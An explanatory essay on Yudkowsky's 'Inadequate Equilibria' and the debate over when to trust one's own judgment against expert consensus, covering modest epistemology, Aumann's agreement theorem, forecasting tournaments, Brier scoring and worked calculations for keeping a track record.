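# Yudkowsky's advice to test your own judgment against expert consensus

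## What the advice says

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks when a person should expect to do something unusually well, or to know better than the people whose job it is to know. Yudkowsky is a decision theorist and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to align smarter-than-human AI with its operators' goals. MIRI published the book, which draws most of its examples from medicine, monetary policy, start-ups and diets. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the question more bluntly, asking when, if ever, it is rational to act as if you know better than your civilisation's "leading experts".

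Yudkowsky advises using incentives to make a first guess about where experts will miss good answers, then correcting that guess through experience. You make a judgment, bet on it if anyone will take the bet, find out what happened, and adjust how much you trust yourself next time. He gives no general rule for how far to defer to experts, meaning to adopt a view because they hold it, whatever their argument. He wants readers to decide separately in each area, "checking the results whenever you can, and building up skill."

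### Modest epistemology and the outside view

Yudkowsky wrote the advice against a view he calls modest epistemology, which holds that you should be very hesitant to trust your own reasoning over that of most people, or of experts. His clearest case, in the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is the software developer Hal Finney, who endorsed "abandoning personal judgment on most matters in favor of the majority view." Finney reasoned that the average person would be right more often by taking the most popular position on as many issues as possible. So he started from the majority view and required good and convincing reasons to leave it, beyond his own opinion seeming sound. Few people go that far, and milder versions defer to the academic mainstream or publicly recognised elite opinion instead of the majority.

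Modest reasoners often cite the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that unskilled people tend to overrate themselves. In the original study, test-takers in the bottom half tended to think they had beaten about 60% of the others, while those in the top half tended to think they had beaten about 70%. Self-ratings are therefore only weak evidence of skill, and modest reasoners conclude that feeling competent should hardly move you from the base rate of 50%. Yudkowsky accepts guarding against overconfidence, which he calls humility, but he objects to a default presumption against yourself that gives little weight to evidence about your own case.

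Yudkowsky also discusses a related recommendation, the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out rather than by its details. He grants that this works for some things. In a 2002 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, people who described their Christmas shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Students who expected to complete assignments ten days before the deadline completed them one day before. When researchers asked about their earlier work, the students also reported finishing one day before the deadline.

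Shopping trips resemble one another, but in newer situations people can pick whichever comparison class suits them, and Yudkowsky holds that the outside view then often "simply can't compete with a good theory." *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a review on the blog Bayesian Investor that shares the book's title, objects that he treats the two approaches as rivals. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock advises a balance, and reports that the best forecasters look for comparison classes even for seemingly unique events. The objection is fair, but the book's own advice partly answers it, because a list of your past judgments and how they turned out is an outside view with yourself as the comparison class. The students remembered how their past judgments had turned out but ignored that record.

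### Inadequacy analysis

Yudkowsky uses the term "inadequacy analysis" for using incentives to predict where institutions will miss good answers. He begins with the short-term relative prices of heavily traded stocks, where this rarely happens. Firms offer people with physics doctorates millions of dollars to work on these prices, pay them more for beating a benchmark, and find out quickly whether they were right. Yudkowsky estimates in *Inadequacy and Modesty* that anyone who spots a systematic error of 1% stands to earn a billion dollars. The trades that earn the money also remove the error, and no committee can veto the correction. He therefore advises anyone who thinks they see a mispriced stock in that market to doubt their own reasoning before they doubt the price.

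The presumption does not hold where those features are missing. Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan. A central bank's governors earn no bonus when the economy grows, and nobody outside the bank can set the money supply in their place, so a mistaken policy can last for years. An outsider who sees the mistake cannot make money from it, because investors see it too and share prices already reflect it. Yudkowsky later groups the causes of such failures into three kinds: decision-makers who do not benefit from deciding well, asymmetric information, and bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing course alone although a better arrangement exists.

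Poor incentives make an error unsurprising, but they don't show that one occurred. Yudkowsky concedes that competence at the Bank of Japan would not have surprised him either. A reader who replied to *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's conclusion, described this gap in terms of probabilities. Inadequacy analysis estimates the chance that society has left an idea untried, given that the idea is good. Someone deciding whether to spend money on the idea needs the chance that it is good, given that society has left it untried. Suppose that one in fifty of your promising ideas is good, and that institutions leave untried four in five of the good ideas and all of the bad ones. An untried idea of yours then has about a 1.6% chance of being good, and that would rise only to 2% if institutions tried none of the good ideas. The fraction of your promising ideas that turn out to be good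 matters most, and the obvious way to estimate it is to keep track of them.

Cynical explanations need checking as well. Yudkowsky gives the example of American infants who died of liver damage. An intravenous feed called Omegaven could have saved them, but sellers could not legally ship it across state lines at the time. If the parents did not much care, as a cynic might suppose, few of them would have made extraordinary efforts, but some drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven from Boston Children's Hospital.

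### Betting, checking and updating

Yudkowsky spreads his practical advice over several chapters. In the sixth, he asks how you should design a brain with flawed reasoning to treat other people's opinions. He would have it predict how accurate each person will be, record how accurate they turn out to be, and correct its estimate when someone proves more or less reliable than predicted. It should judge its own failures by the same standard. It should still spend most of its time on the object level, meaning the question itself (Japan's interest rates, for example), and less on the meta level, meaning who reasons reliably about that question.

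Yudkowsky describes a dispute with Anna Salamon, a colleague who later headed the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. He wanted to write a careful script for teaching people to let go of sunk costs, the time and money they cannot get back. Salamon wanted to find some volunteers and improvise. The script took about two months and failed. Yudkowsky had the better visible reputation as a teacher, so anyone judging by track record would have sided with him. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with Salamon, especially when she has heard his reasons and still disagrees.

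Yudkowsky advises making predictions before seeing results. In the fifth chapter, he asks to see the code for AI experiments before anyone tells him the outcome, so that he can test whether his theory predicted it and neither side can change the criteria afterwards. In the fourth, he tells readers to update hard on each success and failure, because one data point is far better than none. He also tells them to bet real money on everything, because losing a bet makes you feel a mistake that you might otherwise explain away. He had lost $25 betting against the Higgs boson. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he adds that you should test your skills wherever you are likely to learn the answer within the next minute or the next week. He writes that betting against even one other person helps with calibration, the match between your stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

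Yudkowsky doesn't prescribe a tally, a score or a formula in any of these passages. He admits he has no "good, repeatable exercises" for the skill, and his thresholds are loose. In the fourth chapter he says you may worry that a new case is just an anecdote once you have thirty others, but in the conclusion he gives the number as twenty.

*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the most explicit account. It is a supplementary dialogue between Yudkowsky's earlier self, a critic and a masked stranger who is plainly Yudkowsky some years later. When he feels uncertain and will soon learn the truth, he tries to set numeric odds. He once found cryptic notes about a boiler on the whiteboard on his refrigerator and guessed that they concerned his wife's progress through the computer game *Myst*. He first put the probability at 90%, which felt overconfident, so he lowered it to 80% and then, to allow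 for explanations he had not thought of, to 3:1, or 75%. He asked her, and he was right. Later he gave odds of 5:1 against two characters in the television series *House of Cards* having sex, and they did. He compares his adjustments to the delta rule, a way of training neural networks in which each correction is proportional to the error. His error was 25 percentage points for the whiteboard and 83 for the television series, so he should adjust more than three times as much after the second guess.

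For a harder question, Yudkowsky looks for the odds past which he would feel overconfident in either direction. On whether his Harry Potter fan fiction would become a huge success, those odds were 20:1 and 4:1 against. He chose 9:1, or a 10% chance, which is near their geometric mean (√80 ≈ 8.9). He wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, after the story had succeeded, so the 10% illustrates his method but cannot count as a prediction. He calls the whole practice informal and opportunistic, and says he feels guilty about not betting more systematically.

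### Two medical anecdotes

The fourth chapter also has two stories about doctors. In one, Yudkowsky's then-girlfriend got a headache and started seeing blobs of colour, and when she drew them, the left side did not match the right. He had read a lot about exotic brain damage and remembered that strokes need treatment within hours, so he worried during the two hours she waited in the emergency room. She was having her first migraine, and he expects that every nurse they spoke to knew it.

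The other story is about Yudkowsky's dandruff. A dermatologist diagnosed eczema and gave him a steroid cream, which did not cure it, and for eight years he assumed little could be done. Then a ketogenic (very low-carbohydrate) drink he was developing for weight loss seemed to make the dandruff worse. He read online that the fungus *Candida* causes a lot of dandruff and eats ketones, which the body produces on such a diet. He found a paper that rated a 2% ketoconazole shampoo far above the 1% version sold in the United States, and he ordered the stronger one from Thailand. His dandruff soon improved enough for him to wear dark shirts. Dermatologists usually attribute dandruff to a different yeast, *Malassezia*, which the same shampoo kills, so he may have found the right treatment through the wrong explanation.

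The story is also a little unfair to the dermatologist. Doctors often treat the most likely cause first and rely on the patient to come back if the treatment fails. When Yudkowsky went searching, he knew the steroid had failed, but as far as the story goes, the dermatologist never heard about it.

From these and similar cases, he infers that medical competence varies a great deal, measured against what he can find by searching the internet. Always deferring to doctors would have worked well in the emergency room but badly for the dandruff. He concludes that he should not trust either a doctor or himself on an important question without checking.

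### Updating hard, in numbers

Yudkowsky puts no figure on "update hard". A simple model, which is a reconstruction and not his, shows why the advice suits a beginner. Suppose that when you back your own judgment against the experts in some area you are right in a fraction *p* of cases, and that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to you (a uniform prior). After *s* wins in *n* cases, Bayes's rule gives an expected value for *p* of

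(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no cases, the estimate is 1/2, or 50%. A win in the first case raises it to 2/3, or 67%, while a loss lowers it to 1/3, or 33%. After 15 wins in 30 cases, the estimate is 16/32, which is again 50%, but another win raises it only to 17/33, or 51.5%.

The same formula can take another shape:

new estimate = old estimate + (result − old estimate) / (*n* + 3),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is the delta rule with a step that shrinks as cases pile up. It reconciles updating hard with Yudkowsky's habit of moving only a little after each everyday guess. Someone with no earlier cases takes a step of one third of the error, and someone with hundreds takes a tiny one.

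The result depends heavily on the uniform prior. A modest reasoner might start with something close to the belief that amateurs who overrule their doctors are right one time in ten, and give that belief the weight of twenty earlier cases. A first win would then raise the estimate only from 10% to 14%. Yudkowsky answers that other people's experiences are never quite similar to yours, so your first direct test against reality should outweigh many of them. The disagreement is over how many, which the formula cannot settle. The model also assumes that all the cases come from one area, so curing a scalp condition should not make anyone more confident about monetary policy.

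### Three grades of contrarian claim

How many cases you can collect depends on how much you claim. A contrarian is someone who departs from expert consensus, the answer that most recognised specialists give. Yudkowsky thinks finding a contrarian who is right takes far less work than becoming one. He compares finding one to picking the likely winner among four runners in a fifty-kilometre race, and becoming one to winning the race.

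The most ambitious claim is that you could substantially improve on your civilisation's knowledge with years of effort. Yudkowsky expects most people to have between zero and two such cases in a realistic lifetime. He expects a few people to have six to ten, and considers anyone who claims more than ten a crackpot. His own example is his work in decision theory, which others soon improved.

About once a year, you might conclude that with a few weeks of research and a lot of testing, you can combine what other contrarians have already got right into a solution, for yourself alone, that is better than the standard one. The ketogenic drink is an example, as are the 130 light bulbs that Yudkowsky put up to treat his wife's winter depression. Much more often, you will just take a side in an existing dispute among experts, if you can follow the arguments and see good signs of who reasons well.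 For example, Yudkowsky came to disagree with the Bank of Japan because he believed the economist Scott Sumner, whose position many other economists shared.

The frequencies are rough impressions, and they count the times you decide you can do better, when you may be wrong. The ketogenic drink, for example, did not keep Yudkowsky's weight down. Still, they indicate which kinds of judgment could build up a track record. Two cases in a lifetime are too few to learn your hit rate at advancing a field, and at one case a year it takes two decades to reach the twenty after which he would update less strongly. Disputes among experts supply cases much faster, if events settle them.

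## Whether a record can justify disagreeing with experts

When you take a side in a dispute among experts, you disagree with the experts on the other side, most of whom know the subject better than you do. Defenders of modesty doubt that you can have good grounds for this, and they base part of their argument on a theorem.

### The agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) assumed that two people have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their probabilities and trust each other meet this condition, even if they never share their evidence.

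The proof starts with *P*, the set of situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's information divides *P* into cells, and in every cell this person gives the event the same probability, *q*₁, because otherwise *q*₁ would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given *P* is an average over those cells, so it is also *q*₁. The second person's information divides *P* differently, but the same reasoning gives *q*₂. With a shared prior, the event has only one probability given *P*, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

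Aumann gives the example of two people who have a coin of unknown bias and start by treating every bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and the other gets tails. After *s* heads in *n* tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), so the first person's estimate is now 2/3 and the second's is 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knew how often the other had tossed, "2/3" would be harder to interpret, because three heads in four tosses also leads to 2/3. They might then need several rounds of announcements, but they would still end up agreeing.

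Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, review later work that reaches similar results from weaker assumptions. In their example, John and Mary see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. Either may have noticed something the other missed, so Mary has no reason to favour her impression just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, John should favour her impression too. These results don't require John and Mary to be perfect reasoners, and if they are fairly but not completely sure of each other's honesty, only a small disagreement can remain. If both are rational, Mary cannot predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given. Real people can easily predict this. If John says the car is six years old and Mary says three, she can safely bet that his next estimate will be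 above three.

The key assumption is that people share a prior. Cowen and Hanson suspect that most lasting disagreements arise because people start out believing they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise such self-favouring beliefs in others, so Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest.

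Hanson (2006) says in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that an exception could be justified if you have some basis for believing that the process behind your prior was "substantially better at tracking truth" than the process behind other people's. A track record could supply that basis. But if Mary shows John a good record, he should also give her opinion more weight. In theory, then, a record justifies a lasting disagreement only with someone who has not seen it or does not respond to it properly.

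### Lewis's defence of modesty

Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, gave the fullest defence of modesty in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He argues that in almost all cases the probability you assign to a claim should follow the balance of opinion among your epistemic superiors and your epistemic peers, who are as well placed to judge as you are. Your own conviction, he says, should count for no more than one other peer's.

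In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who have heard all of each other's arguments about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knew only this would choose 60%, and Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same. Forecasts are commonly scored by squared error. If the tree is an oak, Adam's error is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, which average 0.20, while the compromise has an error of 0.16. If it is not an oak, their errors average 0.40 and the compromise has 0.36. Either way, the compromise's error is 0.04 lower than their average. But the compromise may not beat the more accurate of the two, so anyone who knows from experience that Adam is better at identifying trees should lean towards his estimate.

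The advantage grows with the number of people. If their errors are independent and centred on the truth, averaging 100 guesses makes the typical error ten times smaller. However, experts often share teachers, data and incentives, and averaging doesn't remove an error they all make. Lewis replies that even if you find a bias in the experts, you still have to show that your own judgment is better. If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too, and the professionals still know more. Most crackpots can also explain why the mainstream rejects them. Confidence doesn't show that your judgment is better either, since people who scored in the bottom half of Dunning and Kruger's tests also thought they were above average.

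Lewis accepts past accuracy as a reason to give someone more weight. If a field's experts have predicted badly, he counts that against them, but he says it only puts you level with them on that point unless you have predicted better in the same field. He would also become less confident in a consensus if a successful contrarian attacked it. But he thinks even the best contrarians are like venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. Suppose contrarians are normally right 5% of the time, and one of them is right 30% of the time. An objection from that person should lower your confidence in the consensus from 95% to 70%, and the contrarian should be 70% confident in it too.

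By that standard, you should believe yourself over the experts only if your record shows that you usually win such disputes. But you can act on an idea without believing it. A 30% chance of being right is enough reason to try a cheap shampoo, and Lewis agrees that people should investigate ideas they expect to be wrong, because otherwise nobody would discover anything.

He therefore suggests keeping two probabilities, one "by my lights" and one that takes everyone else's views into account. If people report only the second, others count the same opinion twice. Suppose Charlie, like Beatrice, would say 40% by his own lights. The average of the three is then 53%, but if Beatrice has already moved to 60% to accommodate Adam, the average rises to 60%. Anyone testing their own judgment needs the first number, since the second mostly measures the judgment of the people they defer to.

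### Rule M

Yudkowsky accepts the agreement theorem but denies that it supports a policy of deferring. Ideal reasoners end up agreeing because each follows the evidence, including the other's opinion, not because they are trying to agree. He compares modesty to imitating someone who knows everything. Such a person would give nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1, but you would learn nothing by pushing your own probabilities towards the extremes.

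An advocate of modesty once suggested to Yudkowsky that people should think of their brains as receivers handed out at random, so nobody can start by assuming that theirs is better than average. Yudkowsky answers that he came to think his was better by learning the rules of probability, noticing when other people broke them, and practising keeping to them. The usual reply is that a crackpot could say the same. Yudkowsky had never seen anyone turn this reply into a formal principle, so he wrote one and called it Rule M, for modesty.

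Rule M starts with everyone who holds a broad kind of belief, such as "I have an above-average way of reasoning." Some of these people trust the Bible, some the words of Muhammad, and some Bayes's rule, and most of them think they differ from the rest. Under Rule M, you assume that you are as fallible as the group is on average, and you ignore which member you are.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that Bayesian reasoning requires you to use all the evidence you have. If you know Bayes's rule, you should estimate the accuracy of people who know it. If you instead consider only that people like their own methods, you discard information because you distrust the conclusion it supports.

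He then draws out three absurd results. First, the receiver picture seems to require him to average his view of God with everyone else's and end up at perhaps 80% belief. When Yudkowsky put this to the advocate, the advocate answered "Just no", and Yudkowsky asked why he could not say the same about interpretations of quantum mechanics. Second, he imagines a superintelligent AI. Many psychiatric patients have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human, and all of them were wrong, so under Rule M the AI should conclude that it is a patient. Third, dreamers usually think they are awake, so you should give about a one-third chance to being asleep now, since people spend roughly a third of their lives asleep. They spend much less time dreaming that they are awake, but even a 5% chance would be absurd.

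The argument about God works against Hal Finney's rule of following the majority, but less well against Lewis. Lewis puts the probability of God's existence at 10%, because believers do not form their views independently and better-informed people tend to be atheists. But to reach that figure, he has to judge for himself whose opinion counts. Yudkowsky points out that a theist could just as well treat priests as the experts, and Lewis admits that these choices leave room for fudging.

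A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky posted the chapters, objected that hardly any modest person would accept Rule M. A consistent modest person recommends modesty only to certain people on certain questions, and can exempt both belief in God and modesty itself. Lewis needs the exemption for modesty itself, because most of the philosophers he might defer to reject a modesty as strong as his. The exemptions avoid the contradiction, but a modest person who uses them must still decide which questions call for modesty. The commenter thought the book's earlier chapters, on incentives, were a good guide to that.

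### Whether the clues work

Someone who is awake has evidence that a dreamer lacks. The economist Robin Hanson, who used to share a blog with Yudkowsky, doubts that the book's readers have comparable evidence of their own good judgment. In *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), he accepts that broken institutions explain how individuals can beat official advice. For example, a driver with a map can often find a better exit than the road signs recommend, because officials place signs partly to please residents who want less traffic. But reasonable people could all agree about that, so it gives nobody a reason to disagree with anyone. It also doesn't show that readers can pick the right side when experts disagree, which is the judgment Yudkowsky expects them to make most often.

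Hanson argues that to justify disagreeing with experts, you would have to judge reliability better than the experts in the dispute, not just better than the general public. Yudkowsky's evidence that he can do so includes knowing Bayes's rule and practising techniques against bias. Hanson replies that Yudkowsky gives no data showing that these clues predict accuracy, or that their effect is large enough to justify the disagreements he recommends. This weakens the argument from Bayesian reasoning. You should take your methods into account, but doing so won't change your estimate if they make no difference to accuracy.

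A record of wins is better evidence than a claim to good methods, because a crackpot can make the claim much more easily than produce the record. The following numbers are a reconstruction. Suppose that one in twenty people who think they can outdo the experts in some field wins 70% of such disputes, and that the rest win 30%. If both groups are equally proud of their methods, your pride isn't evidence of which group you belong to, and your chance of being in the better one stays at 5%. If you then win eight disputes out of ten, that result is (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161, times as likely for someone in the better group, which raises your chance to 89%. The calculation starts from the same average as Rule M but also counts evidence about your own case. It assumes that the record is complete and that somebody judged the disputes fairly.

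### Why Yudkowsky defers to Anna Salamon

Yudkowsky often disagreed with Anna Salamon about ordinary questions, and he had not kept count of who was right more often. In their dispute over the sunk-cost script, she heard and understood his reasons and still disagreed, and he judged that he was more likely to be right. When the script failed, he concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly. He therefore thought that the conditions of Cowen and Hanson's argument actually held between them.

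Yudkowsky treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly. He had been confident that Bostrom should leave academia, until Bostrom founded a successful research institute there. He does not extend this treatment to people in general, because he thinks the world would look extremely different if the average person reasoned like Salamon or Bostrom. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of how well the average expert in a particular field reasons, and Lewis wants him to defer to experts.

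The evidence about Salamon is also thin. It consists mainly of one failure, and her plan was not tested against the script under the same conditions. Another LessWrong commenter argued that an outsider would have trusted neither of them and looked for an experienced teacher.

### What would count as success for modesty

Yudkowsky says he would take modesty seriously if it had a sensible formal basis and if its advocates went on to outperform him and others, "accomplishing great deeds through the strength of their diffidence." The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in a 2017 review of the book that this is the wrong test, because the purpose of modesty is to keep people out of trouble. He gives the example of his father, who used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share. His family would remind him that other buyers had regretted it, and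 he didn't buy, though he still found the presentations convincing. Alexander compares Yudkowsky's test to recommending shares on the grounds that Warren Buffett got rich from them and nobody became a billionaire by not buying any.

Alexander is right that great achievements are a poor measure, since they leave out everyone who ignored the experts and failed. But avoided disasters are just as hard to count, because nobody finds out how most rejected ideas would have turned out. A fairer comparison would score everyone on the same questions and include every answer.

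### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament of this kind among five university teams. According to *Mathematically Aggregating Experts' Predictions of Possible Futures*, thousands of people made over a million forecasts on hundreds of questions, most of which resolved within 12 months. One question in *Compromising Improves Forecasting* (2023) was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. IARPA graded forecasts by Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

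The Good Judgment Project, whose members included Philip Tetlock, won in all four years. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, including Tetlock, 2023) reviews what the project learned. The project recruited volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams of about 10 to 15. Those in teams were more accurate every year. Each year the project called the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them together in elite teams.

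Both sides of the argument about modesty cite Tetlock's results on forecasting. He reports in his book *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters persistently beat professional analysts and small prediction markets. Commitment to updating and self-improvement predicted who would become a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence did. That supports Yudkowsky's view that people can become better than the professionals and know it from their scores. A reader who replied to Yudkowsky's chapter drew the opposite lesson, because careful combinations of many forecasts beat almost every individual, and the exceptions were mostly lucky. But the same reader also thought that superforecasters should usually give little weight to anyone else's forecasts, which conflicts with deferring to the majority.

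The team's own method, as Mellers and colleagues describe it, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. It then moved the combined probability away from 50%, for instance from 70% to 90%, a step known as extremizing. Aumann's coin shows why this can help. If two people each toss it once and get heads, each will estimate a 2/3 chance of heads, and the average of their estimates will also be 2/3. But together they have seen two heads in two tosses, which justifies 3/4. The superforecaster teams did not need this correction, because they had already shared what they knew.

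The tournament also provides some of the data that Hanson asked for. Training volunteers to avoid overconfidence and other biases and to consider several comparison classes made them 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained volunteers. So techniques like Yudkowsky's do help, although the gain is small and the comparison was not with experts. *How Well Did Experts and Laypeople Forecast the Size of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2021) mentions that a group of experienced forecasters on the website Metaculus seems to have outdone infectious-disease modellers on several questions. Because this was again a group, the result is weaker support for one person overruling the experts alone.

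### Where no record exists

Yudkowsky and Lewis both give more weight to people who have been right before, so they disagree mainly about questions where nobody has a relevant record. On those questions, Lewis would go by expertise, intelligence and general good judgment, and if the best-qualified people disagreed, he would not be confident in any answer. Yudkowsky would look at the experts' incentives, follow the arguments himself, and judge who was reasoning well.

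The tournament gives each of them some support. Volunteers who scored higher on tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge made better forecasts, so some signs of good judgment can be measured in advance. Mellers and colleagues also report that the people whose forecasts were closest to the combined forecast were often among the most accurate, so researchers can identify good forecasters before any outcomes are known. This favours modesty, but researchers could confirm it only on questions whose outcomes eventually became known. If most of the crowd shared a mistake, the same method would give the lowest score to the person who avoided it.

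Lewis also passes on an idea from Pablo Stafforini for questions that events may never settle. A contrarian and a sceptic choose an expert, pay the expert to read the contrarian's case, and bet on whether the expert will change their mind. The loser covers the fee. This would give contrarians a record of how well they predict informed opinion, and it would expose arguments that experts had already considered and rejected. It would work less well for the cases that interest Yudkowsky most, where he thinks bad incentives keep experts from seeing or admitting a mistake. A contrarian could be right about such a mistake and still lose the bet.

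## How to keep the record and what it can prove

The procedure that follows is a reconstruction, which combines Yudkowsky's advice with the rules of forecasting tournaments.

### What to write down

Whenever you disagree with expert consensus about something that events could settle, you make an entry before you know the outcome. An entry needs the claim, the experts' probability for it, your own probability, a date, and a rule for deciding on that date whether the claim came true. Forecasters call that decision the resolution. Your own probability should be your estimate before you adjust for the experts' view, which Lewis calls your probability "by my lights".

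"The central bank is creating too little money" is too vague to enter. You could instead enter "If the bank doubles the money supply within two years, consumer prices will rise by an average of at least 2% a year over the next three", because people who disagree about economics can still agree on whether that happened. If the bank doesn't double the money supply in that time, you mark the entry void.

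The experts' probability is the hardest part to fill in. Few specialists publish numbers, and a contrarian who has to guess will be tempted to overstate their certainty. It helps to find someone who holds the consensus view and will bet on it, because the odds that person accepts give you a probability you didn't make up. This is a reason to follow Yudkowsky's advice to bet on everything, in addition to the fact that losing a bet hurts.

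The record also has to include every disagreement, even the embarrassing ones, because otherwise you depend on a friend to remember them. When Yudkowsky criticised the Bank of Japan in a draft, a friend he calls John asked how he could claim to know. John had seen him make contrarian claims that turned out badly wrong, such as endorsing Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity.

Finally, you keep a separate list for each field and each grade of claim.

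### Why counting wins misleads

Suppose that on ten claims the experts say 5% and you say 30%. You both think each claim is probably false. If you count a win whenever a claim comes true, you will lose most of the time even if 30% is exactly right. The Brier score avoids this problem. If two of the ten come true, yours is

(2 × 0.7² + 8 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.170,

and lower is better.

| Claims that come true | Your score | Experts' score |
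|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.090 | 0.003 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.130 | 0.093 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.170 | 0.183 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.210 | 0.273 |

Suppose you give each of ten claims a 30% chance of being true and the experts give each 5%. You beat the experts if two of the claims turn out to be true, but they beat you if only one does. The break-even point is halfway between the two forecasts, at 17.5%, so a single claim can change who wins. Two true claims are only about three times as likely if your 30% is right as they are if the experts' 5% is right.

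The result also depends on recording the experts' estimate honestly. If they would really have said 20%, they score 0.160 when two of the claims are true, and they win.

### How slowly proof comes

Now suppose that you take sides in evenly balanced disputes, where someone who guessed would be right half the time, and that you are really right 65% of the time. You want a test that a guesser would pass only 5% of the time and that you would pass 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of claims is

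(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35))² / 0.15² ≈ 67,

and you would have to win about 41 of them. A true hit rate of 80% would take only about 15 claims to show, but a rate of 60% would take about 153. Eight wins in ten looked so convincing in the earlier example because the choice there was between 70% and 30%.

Collecting 67 claims takes a little over a year at one dispute a week, but most of a lifetime at one a year, the rate Yudkowsky expects for home-made solutions. Sharply revising your estimate of your own skill after the first few results can make it more accurate, but it won't give anyone else much reason to believe you.

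Pooling disputes from different fields reaches 67 sooner, but it can hide poor judgment in one of them. Someone who wins 42 of 60 disputes about television and sport, and 1 of 7 about monetary policy, has 43 wins in 67 and passes the test, but should still avoid disputing the experts on monetary policy. The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. Five predictions about Japan that all rest on one theory of money will tend to succeed or fail together, so they count for little more than one.

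### What the Higgs bet was worth

Yudkowsky's $25 bet against the Higgs boson shows how much a single entry in the record can prove. He bet at even odds that physicists would never find the particle, after they had already ruled out 90% of its possible masses. He had read diatribes against string theory and doubted that theorists could predict a new kind of particle with prior odds better than 9:1.

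Suppose that all the masses were equally likely, and that physicists would find the particle if it existed. A real Higgs boson then had a one-in-ten chance of lying in the part of the range that they had not yet ruled out, so their failure to find it elsewhere had cut the odds that it existed to a tenth of what they were. An even bet breaks even if the prior odds were 10:1. At 9:1, the odds had dropped to 0.9:1, a probability of 47%, and betting against discovery was worth $1.32 to him on average. By his own estimate, then, he was nearly as likely to lose as to win.

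After the discovery, Yudkowsky updated strongly in favour of physicists' other predictions, such as dark matter, and made no more bets like that one. How far he should have updated depends on whether he counts the evidence from when he made the bet or from the start of the search. One hypothesis might be that predictions of this kind hold 99% of the time, and another that they hold 50% of the time. When he made the bet, the chance of a discovery was about 91% on the first hypothesis and 9% on the second, so the discovery favours 99% by 10:1. At the start of the search, the chance of finding the particle in the last tenth of the range was 9.9% on the first and 5% on the second, so finding it there favours 99% by only 2:1. The second ratio is smaller because it includes the empty nine-tenths of the range, which favoured 50% by 5:1.

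Someone who had already come to trust the theorists less as the search went on should apply the full 10:1. Yudkowsky's doubts seem to have come from his reading about string theory, and if he had not also lowered his trust in the theorists because part of the range was empty, 2:1 is closer. An entry should therefore note which evidence you have already counted.

### The Bank of Japan

The outcome of the book's most prominent success is hard to judge. Less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank of Japan, under its new governor Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports in *Inadequacy and Modesty* that Japan immediately had growth of 2.3% in real GDP (RGDP, or output adjusted for inflation), "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP". He concludes that a lack of money had kept the economy that far below capacity, and that trillions of dollars were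 at stake.

Matthew Barnett checked the official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). He found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but he could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Inflation stayed below the Bank of Japan's 2% target until 2022, apart from a brief jump in 2014 that almost certainly came from a sales-tax rise. The Hoover Institution's *Inflation Targeting in Japan, 2013–2023* supports his account of the earlier trend, reporting average growth of 0.6% a year from 1998 to 2012. Barnett objects that Yudkowsky used a mistaken account of the data to show that he could know better than experts. He doesn't think the Bank was wrong to create more money.

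Scott Sumner, the economist whose judgment Yudkowsky had trusted, replied to Barnett in the comments on *Kuroda's replacement* (2023), a post on Sumner's blog, The Money Illusion. He called "trillions of dollars" excessive, since extra money does not raise output in the long run. But he thought the policy had raised real GDP for a time. Share prices had responded as if it would, unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006, and growth had held up although the working-age population was growing much more slowly. He wrote that Barnett's evidence was as cursory as Yudkowsky's and showed only that Yudkowsky "might be wrong". Sumner was hardly a neutral judge, but he noted that Paul Krugman, whose views on monetary policy are very different, also thought Kuroda's policy had worked to some extent.

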